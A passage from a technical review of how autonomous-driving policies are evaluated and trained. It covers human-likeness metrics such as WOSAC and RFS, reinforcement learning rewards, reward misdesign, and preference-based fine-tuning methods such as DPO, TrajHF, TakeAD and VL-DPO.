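The results of such a test depend on which pairs it includes. In a later study, *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs because they considered the choice ambiguous, for example between creeping forward and standing still. On the remaining 862 pairs, EPDMS agreed with the annotator 56.5% of the time, DriveCritic's model 76.3%, and their own system 82.8%.

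There were also exactly 304 progress pairs in which the annotator had preferred the human's slower path. The human's path has an ADE of zero, so ADE always ranks it first, and this was right in 608 (70.5%) of the remaining pairs. The annotator had preferred the human's path in exactly 608 lane-keeping pairs. These matches suggest that the filter removed every progress pair in which the annotator had preferred the slower path, although Sun and colleagues describe only a manual check for ambiguity. If so, the filtered test no longer measures whether a judge can recognise caution in those scenes.

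Sun and colleagues also asked people whether human drivers had driven reasonably, a question that doesn't assume the driver was right. People judged 33,577 two-second clips of human driving that had scored badly on the rules. They accepted 84.7% of the clips and rejected 15.3%, including some in which the driver ran a red light or cut a corner through the oncoming lane.

Their system, DriveJudge, keeps the rules but uses a vision-language model to select which ones apply. If a truck blocks the lane, the model can switch off the lane-keeping check while ordinary code still calculates whether the car would hit anything. On 1,083 test clips, DriveJudge scored a reasonable clip higher than an unreasonable one about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. These clips, too, came from scenes the researchers had selected because the rules scored them badly.

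### Scoring resemblance to human traffic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) tests simulated road users, which engineers need for closed-loop tests. It uses no raters. Its designers, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), define realism in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* as matching the full range of human behaviour.

An entrant's software receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each road user, the benchmark then builds histograms of nine measurements, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. The score for one measurement is high if the recorded values were common in the simulations:

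$$
m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\right).
$$

Here $x_t$ is the recorded value at time $t$, $p(x_t)$ is the share of simulated values that fall in the same histogram bin, and $T$ is the number of recorded moments. The final score is a weighted average over all measurements and scenes. A 2025 revision added a measurement for running red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents*.

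Suppose a driver travels at 10 metres per second for four seconds, sees a pedestrian, and continues at 5 metres per second for another four. A simulation that copies this drive perfectly has half its speeds in each bin, so $p=0.5$ throughout and $m=0.5$. A simulated driver who starts at 5 and speeds up to 10 as the pedestrian steps out produces the same histogram, so it gets the same speed score. Only other measurements, such as the collision check, could separate the two. Pooling the time steps gives simulated drivers some freedom in when they act, but it prevents even an exact copy from getting the maximum score. In the 2023 challenge, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall.

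### A lower score for making no mistakes

Cornelisse argues that this score is a poor measure of human-like driving in a policy meant for a real car. Collisions and departures from the road make up half of the score, which counts only whether each simulation has such an event, not how many. On a set of scenes without recorded errors, Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 copies of the recorded drive, and the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding all 32 collisions to a single copy barely changed the score.

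The recordings themselves contain errors. In a random sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Almost all the collisions must be labelling mistakes, because the dataset shows ordinary driving, but a policy still loses points for not reproducing them. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene where noise made the human's car appear to hit the edge of the road, and a safer policy scored lower than one that stayed closer to the recording.

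Cornelisse then tested an imaginary driver who followed the recorded paths exactly but never collided or left the road. This driver scored 0.72, far below an exact copy with the errors left in, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

For simulated traffic, some of this is intentional. Montali and colleagues warn that removing collisions amounts to "trimming the tail" of human behaviour, because a self-driving car has to cope with the distracted drivers on real roads. Cornelisse accepts that the benchmark's designers did not present it as a test for driving policies. But researchers also use it as a general measure of human-likeness. For example, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers it to nuPlan's safety checks for this purpose.

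A driving model can resemble human drivers more closely than another and still cause more collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared an imitation model trained on Waymo's whole motion dataset with a policy trained mostly by trial and error, with half an hour of human driving as a guide. The imitation model had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but in replayed human traffic it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for the other policy.

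### What each score counts as human

| Score | What counts as human | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| RFS | Staying near a path that people approved | Trained raters |
| DriveCritic | Being the better of two paths | One researcher |
| WOSAC | Producing similar speeds, gaps and errors | Recorded traffic |

A car that stops for a pedestrian earlier than the recorded driver did gets a high RFS if raters approved a path that also stops early, and may lose points if none of the three rated paths does. DriveCritic's annotator might prefer the early stop to the recorded path or might find it too timid. The WOSAC score tends to be lower if simulated drivers often stop early and the recorded driver didn't, regardless of what people think of the stop.

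RFS and DriveCritic therefore measure whether people approve of the driving, while WOSAC measures how closely the motion resembles real traffic. None of the three changes the scene to test what caused the plan. AutoVLA, whose plans hardly changed when researchers erased a pedestrian, has an RFS of 7.56, less than half a point below the best score that Xu and colleagues discuss. The two tests used different scenes, so the results don't conflict, but a good RFS doesn't rule out that a model's plans barely respond to pedestrians.

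### What the raters can and cannot see

People often disagree about driving, but few published studies report how often raters agree. Xu and colleagues give no figure for Waymo's raters. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people judged whether automatic emergency braking had been justified, and all three agreed in just over two-thirds of cases. The study attributes the disagreement partly to the display, which showed boxes moving on a map but not the driver's view or the surrounding traffic.

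*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) deliberately used this limited view, showing pairs of simplified overhead videos to 21 people so that they had the same information as the ranking software. This is a fair way to check whether the software's ranking looks reasonable, but it doesn't show what the same people would prefer with a full view of the road.

Waymo's raters, by contrast, see camera images as well as the map and can watch what everybody did next. If a pedestrian stayed on the kerb, a rater may deduct a point for unnecessary braking, although a careful driver could not have known that the pedestrian would stay there. The recorded road users also can't react to the path the rater is grading.

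None of these raters feels the car's motion. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their comparisons because it is hard to judge by eye, and Waymo's scale covers it only through unnecessary or sudden braking. Passengers can also care about differences too small for RFS to register. In the German simulator study, for example, the passive car moved about 20 centimetres further from oncoming lorries. RFS always allows a sideways tolerance of at least 50 centimetres, so a plan could get the same grade with or without that extra room.

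## What changes when the policy is trained on consequences instead of copies?

Reinforcement learning scores the policy's driving during training, and the policy learns by trial and error to increase that score, called the reward. In simulation, adding rewards to imitation has greatly reduced collisions, and some recent policies use no human paths. But somebody still has to write the reward, and published rewards often rank driving in ways few people would accept.

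### From a recorded path to a reward

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$
\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],
$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a simulated car loses a point for hitting the pedestrian at the crossing and gains one for reaching its destination. It drives the scene many times with small random variations. Training makes the actions that led to better results than expected more likely, and those that led to worse results less likely. The cloning loss never mentioned the pedestrian, but this reward does. A policy that brakes only when its own brake light is on would also lose the point.

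Closed-loop training doesn't always involve a reward. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes DAgger as closed-loop too. When no expert is available during training, engineers can use closed-loop imitation of recordings instead, as *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains. The table below extends a comparison from *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022).

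| Training method | Copies an expert? | Policy's actions change what it sees? | Uses a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes, on request | Yes | No |
| Closed-loop imitation, such as RoaD | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning plus imitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

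### BC-SAC: imitation with two penalties

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, combined imitation and reinforcement learning in a method called BC-SAC. It maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].
$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is behaviour cloning, which favours policies that give a high probability to the human's action $a$ in each recorded situation $s$ in the dataset $\mathcal D$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The reward consists of two penalties:

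$$
R=\min(d_{\text{obj}}-1,\,0)+\mathrm{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0).
$$

$d_{\text{obj}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 3 metres inside the road edge gets $-0.6+0=-0.6$. A car one metre beyond the edge loses 2 points.

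The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The policy received maps and the positions of other vehicles, not images, and the other road users replayed their recorded movements. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to have a collision or near miss in them. The researchers counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. These are the results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments:

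| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation and 55% less often than plain cloning. Over all segments, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less distance, which may account for some of its safety. In a further test, adding a small reward for progress made the car go much further without many more failures.

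### Why the imitation term stays

Because the reward consists only of two penalties, a car parked well away from traffic gets zero, the highest possible reward. Imitation teaches the policy to move, and also to keep its lane and stop at red lights, which the reward leaves out. Without imitation, the policy swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one example it slowed down inside a junction and a replayed car hit it from behind. Imitation also keeps the car near the recorded path, where the replayed traffic is still realistic.

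Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures from BC-SAC and 40 from closed-loop imitation. BC-SAC clipped an object in 8 failures, compared with 16 for imitation, and left the road in 2, compared with 8. But it collided after moving into another lane in 7 failures, and imitation never did. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the reward, which penalises closeness to objects and road edges but does not take lanes into account.

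### Practising in reconstructed streets

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, applied reinforcement learning to a policy that drives from camera images, which BC-SAC didn't have to process. They first trained the policy by imitation on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then reconstructed 4,305 risky clips of dense traffic on real streets, used 3,968 for further training and kept 337 for testing.

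The policy chose its steering and speed every half-second. It received a penalty for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far from the human's heading. Any of these events ended the run, partly because the rendered images become unreliable afterwards. Training alternated between steps of reinforcement learning in the reconstructions and steps of imitation on real recordings.

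| Reinforcement steps : imitation steps | Scenes with a collision | Mean distance from human's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 0.24 m |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 0.35 m |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 0.26 m |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 0.32 m |

The four-to-one mixture had a collision rate of 8.9%, about a third of the 27.0% for VADv2, the best of three existing imitation-based models. The first row, at 22.9%, is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model as the mixture. Reinforcement learning alone was safer than imitation alone but followed the human less closely. Even that version began as an imitation policy, and two of its four penalties still depended on the human's path.

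Removing the penalty for hitting moving objects raised the collision rate to 23.8%, no better than imitation alone. Practice in the reconstructed streets wasn't enough without that penalty. Gao and colleagues hoped that reinforcement learning would also teach the policy the real causes of driving decisions, but a lower collision rate doesn't show that it did. AutoVLA's training includes reinforcement learning too, and its plans hardly changed when researchers erased the pedestrian. In RAD's reconstructed streets, other traffic repeats its recorded movements, so the policy can't learn how other drivers would respond to it.

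### ZTRS: scoring every path

Some researchers have removed human paths from the training targets altogether. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, gave a camera-based policy a fixed menu of 16,384 four-second paths. For each recorded scene, they computed the EPDMS of every path on the menu. Training then raises

$$
\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\pi(a\mid s)\,\Psi(s,a),
$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the menu, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to path $a$ in scene $s$, and $\Psi(s,a)$ is the path's score, minus a penalty for abrupt changes from the previous plan and rescaled so that the average is zero. In the earlier example of a crate in the road, the paths on both sides get positive values and the path into the crate gets a negative one. The policy can therefore favour either side without averaging them. This is offline reinforcement learning, since the policy never drives during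 training. The menu itself comes from clustering paths in the nuPlan dataset, so recorded driving still determines which manoeuvres are available.

Training on the reward did not beat imitation on ordinary scenes, even though the reward was almost the same as the test score. With the same image network, the reward-trained version scored 85.3 and a version that imitated human drivers scored 86.2. On NAVSIM's harder two-stage test, ZTRS scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for an imitation-based model with the same image network. In closed loop on HUGSIM, the simulator that renders reconstructed streets, ZTRS scored almost the same as that type of model (28.9 against 28.6).

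### TerraTransfer: learning to drive before learning to see

Reinforcement learning needs enormous amounts of practice, and rendering camera images for all of it is slow. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, therefore trained the driving part of their model without images, in a simulator where cars are boxes and roads are lines. One policy controls every car, so the traffic improves as the policy does. This method is called self-play, and programs have used it to learn chess and Go by playing against themselves. The researchers gave each car random weights for collisions, comfort and other goals, which produced both careful and careless drivers. In 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, the cars covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres.

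The researchers then froze the driving policy and trained a camera network to work with it. They used 1.83 million frames, about 51 hours, each pairing a real image with the positions of the road users in it. The frozen policy used the positions to assign a probability to each possible action, and the camera network learned to produce similar probabilities from the image. The images came from cars driven by people, but the training did not use the drivers' paths as targets.

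On 88 HUGSIM scenarios, the camera policy scored 0.490, compared with 0.360 for LTF, the best of the standard imitation models. ECO, a stronger system that also started from imitation, came much closer at 0.452. In the most extreme scenarios, where other vehicles may try to hit the car, ECO scored 0.255 and the camera policy 0.150. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Xiong and colleagues had to measure comfort and time to collision differently for a policy that outputs one action at a time.

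The simulator limits what this policy can learn about human traffic. It represents road users as boxes, without brake lights or hand signals. Training included few pedestrians and cyclists, and the simulator only partly supported junctions with traffic lights.

### DriveZero and the human driver's score

*DriveZero* (2026), a September technical report by the carmaker Xiaomi, also begins with a program that learns without images. This teacher starts from random behaviour and drives in simulated worlds built from nuPlan recordings. Its reward at each step is

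$$
r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right).
$$

Here, $h_t$ is a penalty for serious events such as collisions, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the run and 0 otherwise, $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal, and 110 is the number of steps in a run. The six values $q_{t,k}$, each between 0 and 1, measure safety, compliance with rules and comfort. Because these values are multiplied, a step that scores 0 on one of them gets no credit for the other five.

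A camera model then learns to copy the teacher's paths, so it still learns by imitation, but it imitates a program. It proposes 64 paths, and a separate part of the model predicts each path's scores on the components of PDMS, NAVSIM's rule-based score, and selects the best path. When trained with extra simulated scenes, the model scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, above the human drivers' 94.8.

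| Component | Human drivers | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays in drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero beats the human drivers only on progress. Its five extra points of progress add about 2.1 points to PDMS ($5\times5/12$), which more than offsets its losses on the other measures. Those losses still matter, because DriveZero's plan leaves the drivable area in roughly 70 of the test's 12,000 or so scenes. The human drivers never did, partly because the benchmark excludes scenes where the human scored badly.

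The extra progress doesn't seem to come from abandoning human paths, either. In a smaller version of the system, the researchers replaced the teacher's paths with recorded human ones and kept the rest. That version scored 92.0 for progress, also well above the human drivers' 87.5. Its PDMS was 93.9, slightly higher than the 93.6 with the teacher's paths. Using the teacher's paths gave a higher PDMS, 94.4, only when the researchers added paths to alternative destinations, which recordings can't supply. Both versions chose among their proposals by predicting the benchmark's own score, which probably explains why both drove further than people.

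Whether driving further is better depends on the scene. *DriveZero* shows examples where the human hesitates or stays put on a road that looks clear, while the policy drives on. Some drivers were surely just slow, but DriveCritic's annotator often preferred the human's slower path, and a policy gets no credit on PDMS for that kind of restraint.

Other tests give better evidence that the policy drives well. In closed loop on HUGSIM, *DriveZero* reports a score of 46.6, compared with 38.1 for DrivoR, an imitation model given the same extra simulated scenes, and 38.5 for the self-play policy of Rowe and colleagues. (These scores can't be compared with TerraTransfer's 0.490 because they cover different scenarios. UniAD beats LTF on these but loses to it on TerraTransfer's.) Xiaomi has also driven a few real cars with the teacher program, but reports no crash or intervention rates.

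### Does the reward rank driving as people would?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a reward and applies them to 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for driving. One check is whether the reward ranks two imagined drives the way almost everybody would. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked, which the researchers assumed anybody would prefer. They could calculate the total reward for both drives in nine of the studies, and in seven of those the crash earned more.

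Another check measures how much risk a reward accepts. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$
G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).
$$

Knox and colleagues converted $p$ into kilometres per crash and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would have been acceptable.

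PDMS passes the first check, since a crash scores 0 and a parked car with clear road ahead scores 7/12. It does badly on the second. A perfect drive scores 1, so the equation gives $p=7/12$, and a planner that crashes in five scenes out of twelve and drives perfectly in the others scores the same as one that never moves. BC-SAC's penalties fail in the opposite direction, because no successful drive can earn more than staying parked.

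A reward with a small crash penalty can still produce a car that rarely crashes. If the policy can learn to reach its destination safely, doing so earns more reward than crashing or waiting, however small the penalty. The reward weights matter when the policy has to choose between risk and delay, as when turning across traffic. If the penalty is heavy early in training, when the policy still drives badly, it may learn that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

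They also found that at least 13 of the 19 studies rewarded ways of driving rather than results, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Tuning a reward this way can hide faults that appear only in other situations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, and noted that people can't realistically do some of them for a task as complex as driving.

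### Thirty minutes of human driving

A policy that maximises a reward may reach its destination safely but drive in a way no person would. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with a deliberately simple reward: +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. By the calculation above, a crash on every second trip would be acceptable under this reward. The trained policy was far safer than that, with an at-fault collision in 2.1% of scenes when the other road users replayed human driving. But it drove very fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other cars.

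The policy's haste comes partly from the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a point earned after 38 steps is worth 0.68, and a point earned after 64 steps is worth only 0.53. The policy therefore earns more reward the earlier it arrives, whereas most people are content to arrive on time.

The researchers' remedy was to clone 30 minutes of human driving and keep the resulting policy, $\tau$, as a reference during self-play. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

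$$
L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right].
$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the clone's in situation $o$. Suppose the clone brakes with probability 0.8 and otherwise continues. The penalty is about 0.03 if the policy brakes with probability 0.7, and about 0.83 if it brakes with probability 0.2. This penalty applies in any situation the policy reaches while driving, whereas BC-SAC's imitation term covers only recorded situations.

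With this reference, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenes, and the WOSAC realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. The regularised policies kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. They took 64 steps on average to reach their goals instead of 38, and their average distance ahead of or behind the human fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6. Their collisions were also milder, with only 2% involving a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

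Adding human data also raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the share it completed without any incident hardly changed (96.7% and 96.8%). More human data did not raise the realism score further, so it stayed below that of pure imitation. The regularised policies caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of 200 especially difficult scenes.

### The case for driving better than people

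Another view is that resembling human drivers is the wrong goal. *DriveZero* argues that a policy trained on recordings is limited by the quality and variety of the recorded driving, and *ZTRS* adds that demonstrations can be noisy or poor. People roll through stop signs and look away from the road, so it makes little sense to penalise a car for driving differently if it can avoid their crashes.

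This argument is convincing for skills such as reacting quickly or watching every direction at once. It is weaker for conventions, such as who goes first when two cars arrive together, because the right action depends on what the other driver expects. Cars that practise only with copies of themselves can settle on a convention that works among themselves but differs from the one human drivers follow.

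A policy can score better than human drivers and still drive in a way passengers don't want. DriveZero exceeded the human score by making more progress, and policies trained by self-play without human data hurried, but in several simulator studies people wanted a car to drive more cautiously than they do. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a policy hurry. On ordinary scenes, the version of ZTRS trained on rewards scored 84.1 on progress, compared with 88.5 for the version trained to imitate people.

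Nobody has yet tested the policies of Cornelisse and colleagues in traffic with real drivers. The other road users in their tests replayed recordings, followed simple rules or ran the same policy, so it is still unknown whether a policy can learn enough driving conventions from half an hour of human driving to handle a busy junction.

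## Can people's preferences be trained into a driving policy?

Engineers can train a policy to favour one kind of driving over another by giving it pairs of paths with the better one marked. But in published driving research, people seldom mark the pairs themselves. The labels usually come from safety rules, a program that drives in a simulator, or another AI model, and the policy learns that source's standards.

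### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of two candidate paths for one scene and a label for the better one. At the pedestrian crossing, suppose the car slows early and waits on path $y^w$, but slows late and passes close behind the pedestrian on path $y^l$. (The letters stand for "winner" and "loser".)

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns people's choices between such paths into numbers. It assumes that each path has a hidden score $r$, and that people choose a path more often the further its score exceeds the other's:

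$$
P(y^w \text{ preferred}\mid o)=\sigma\big(r(o,y^w)-r(o,y^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.
$$

Here $o$ is what the policy observes. When two paths have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. If one path scores 1 point higher, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, they choose it 95% of the time.

The older way to use this model is to train a second network to predict $r$ from people's choices, then use its output as the reward for reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write a reward by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) applied this method to simulated road users, learning the reward from human judgements of realism. The method needs two training stages, and the second, reinforcement learning, can be unstable.

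### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward network. Suppose a policy maximises $r$ but pays a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the imitation-trained policy. The best policy under these terms multiplies the reference's probability for each path by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The changes in probability therefore reveal the difference in reward, and substituting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss:

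$$
L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid o)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid o)}\right]\right).
$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$. Suppose the reference gives the early-slowing path a probability of 20% and the late-slowing path 40%. Training starts from the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.69$. Later, the policy gives the two paths 30% and 20%. The early-slowing path is now 1.5 times as likely as it was and the late-slowing path half as likely, so the bracket equals $\log 3=1.10$. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls to 0.29. With $\beta=0.1$, it is still 0.64, so training keeps raising the probability of the early-slowing path relative to the late-slowing one.

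The loss can fall even when the better path becomes less likely, because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the policy gave the paths 10% and 5%, the loss with $\beta=1$ would fall further, to 0.22, although the better path would be half as likely as at the start. The lost probability would have gone to paths that nobody compared. This is one reason to combine DPO with imitation, as the driving studies below do.

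### TrajHF and the aggressive driver

The TrajHF method, from *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to learning from people. The researchers, several of them at the carmaker Li Auto, wanted a diffusion planner to drive more aggressively, for instance by using the oncoming lane to overtake a cyclist. Labelling ordinary driving by hand was inefficient because most of it shows no particular style, so they used takeovers, in which a driver takes control back from the car. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used the classes to find similar scenes in a large collection of drives. This produced 4,489 clips of people driving aggressively.

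The training itself uses no comparisons between paths. For each scene the planner proposes eight paths, and each path's reward $r_k$ is higher the closer it lies to the aggressive driver's recorded path. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each path with the rest of its group:

$$
A_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.
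$$

Training makes paths with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely. Human preferences therefore influence the policy through the choice of recordings, and the policy still learns to match a recorded path.

Five professional annotators compared plans in 199 clips without knowing which model had produced each one. In 75% of cases, they judged that TrajHF's plan fitted the aggressive style at least as well as the original planner's, compared with 65% for ordinary supervised training on the same clips. Both figures include ties, and the researchers had picked clips where the original planner's style was clearly wrong. The annotators were asked only whether the driving fitted the requested style, not whether they would want to ride in the car.

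Training also made the planner's proposals less varied. On the aggressive clips, the average error of its proposals fell from 1.49 to 1.12 metres, but the error of its closest proposal rose from 0.77 to 0.88 metres. The paper's headline PDMS of 94.0 comes from the planner's design and from choosing among 100 candidate paths, so it is not evidence for preference training.

### DriveDPO: rules as the judge

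DriveDPO, the method of Shang and colleagues, builds its pairs from NAVSIM's rule-based score and the recorded human path. The policy chooses from a menu of 8,192 paths. In the first stage, it learns to give each path $a$ a probability proportional to

$$
\mathrm{Sim}(a)^{0.1}\times\mathrm{PDMS}(a),
$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures closeness to the human's path. The small exponent gives the rules much more influence. A path with a hundredth of another's similarity keeps 63% of its weight, while a path with half the PDMS keeps only 50%.

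The DPO stage samples 1,024 paths from the policy and picks the one with the best combined score as the winner. The loser is the path closest to the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. These pairs train the policy to avoid plans that look human but are dangerous, such as one that stops a metre too late behind a lorry.

| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the human path only | 82.5 |
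| PDMS only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO with best and worst paths as pairs | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO with human-like but unsafe losers | 90.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding the rules in the first stage, and DPO added 1.2 points. The human path also helped, since the policy trained on PDMS alone caused more collisions. But PDMS is both the training signal and the test score, so a higher PDMS is weak evidence of better driving. The full method had a Driving Score of 62.0 in closed loop on Bench2Drive. Shang and colleagues give no Bench2Drive score for the version without DPO, so the effect of the preference pairs on closed-loop driving is unknown.

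The threshold also limits what the policy can learn from the pairs. A PDMS below 0.3 nearly always means a collision or leaving the road. A path that frightens a pedestrian without hitting anyone will rarely be the losing path in a pair, so the policy learns little about avoiding such paths.

### TakeAD: a program that grabs the wheel

When a human driver takes over, the takeover supplies a preference pair, with the driver's action as the winner and the policy's planned action as the loser. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, found no public dataset of real takeovers, so they simulated them in CARLA with the rule-based program PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite runs alongside the policy and takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the policy's.

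Each round of training collects about 6,000 to 9,000 examples. The policy first imitates the program's corrections, as in DAgger, and then trains on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. Imitation makes the correction more likely, and training on the pairs also makes the policy's own mistaken choice less likely. Over several rounds, the Driving Score on Bench2Drive rose from 61.8 to 71.4 and the success rate from 25% to 41%.

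The pairs' contribution is less clear. After a single round, the Driving Score was 63.6 with imitation alone, 63.4 with pairs alone and 65.9 with both, differences small enough to be chance variation between runs in CARLA. The success rate was also slightly higher with both (35%) than with imitation alone (30%) or pairs alone (33%). A hand-written rule helped more than a round of training. The policy tended to stay still after stopping, so Liu and colleagues made the car creep forward after 2.5 seconds if no vehicle was ahead. That rule had already raised the Driving Score from 56.3 to 61.8.

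PDM-Lite intervenes only for danger or a large steering error. Human drivers also take over because the car is too timid, too abrupt or in the wrong lane for their exit. Li Auto's six classes of takeover cover some of these reasons, but TakeAD's simulated takeovers can't reflect them.

### VL-DPO: a language model as the judge

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, to judge driving paths. They started with a Waymo planner that uses maps and tracked road users to propose 12 paths for each scene. Gemini received camera images from the past four seconds, an overhead drawing of each path, the car's speed and its route. It answered a series of questions about the scene and its risks, then picked one path. Pairing that path with each of the others gave 11 pairs per scene.

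The researchers scored the results with the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) on WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare events.

| Training | RFS | ADE (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the raters' top path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation plus DPO on the raters' grades | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation plus DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

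DPO alone improved RFS slightly but moved the plans further from the path raters liked best. It worked much better when combined with imitation. The largest single improvement came from imitating a path that people had chosen.

Gemini's labels gave a higher RFS than the raters' own, but the raters' labels gave the lower ADE. The higher RFS may reflect the number of pairs rather than better judgment of people's preferences. Raters graded only three paths per scene, which makes at most three pairs, while Gemini's choice made 11. The paths Gemini picked were only slightly better than those the planner being trained rated most likely, with an average RFS of 7.30 compared with 7.23.

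Machine labels are cheap, and the car doesn't need to run Gemini after training. But if Gemini fails to detect a pedestrian, its label can reward a path that doesn't account for them. General models are also unreliable when the choice between paths is close, as GPT-5's results in the DriveCritic study showed.

### Training on the raters' score

Human grades can also serve directly as the reward for training a policy. Three vision-language models in Waymo's 2025 WOD-E2E challenge seem to offer a natural experiment. All three build on versions of the open model Qwen2.5 and learned to write out reasoning about the scene.

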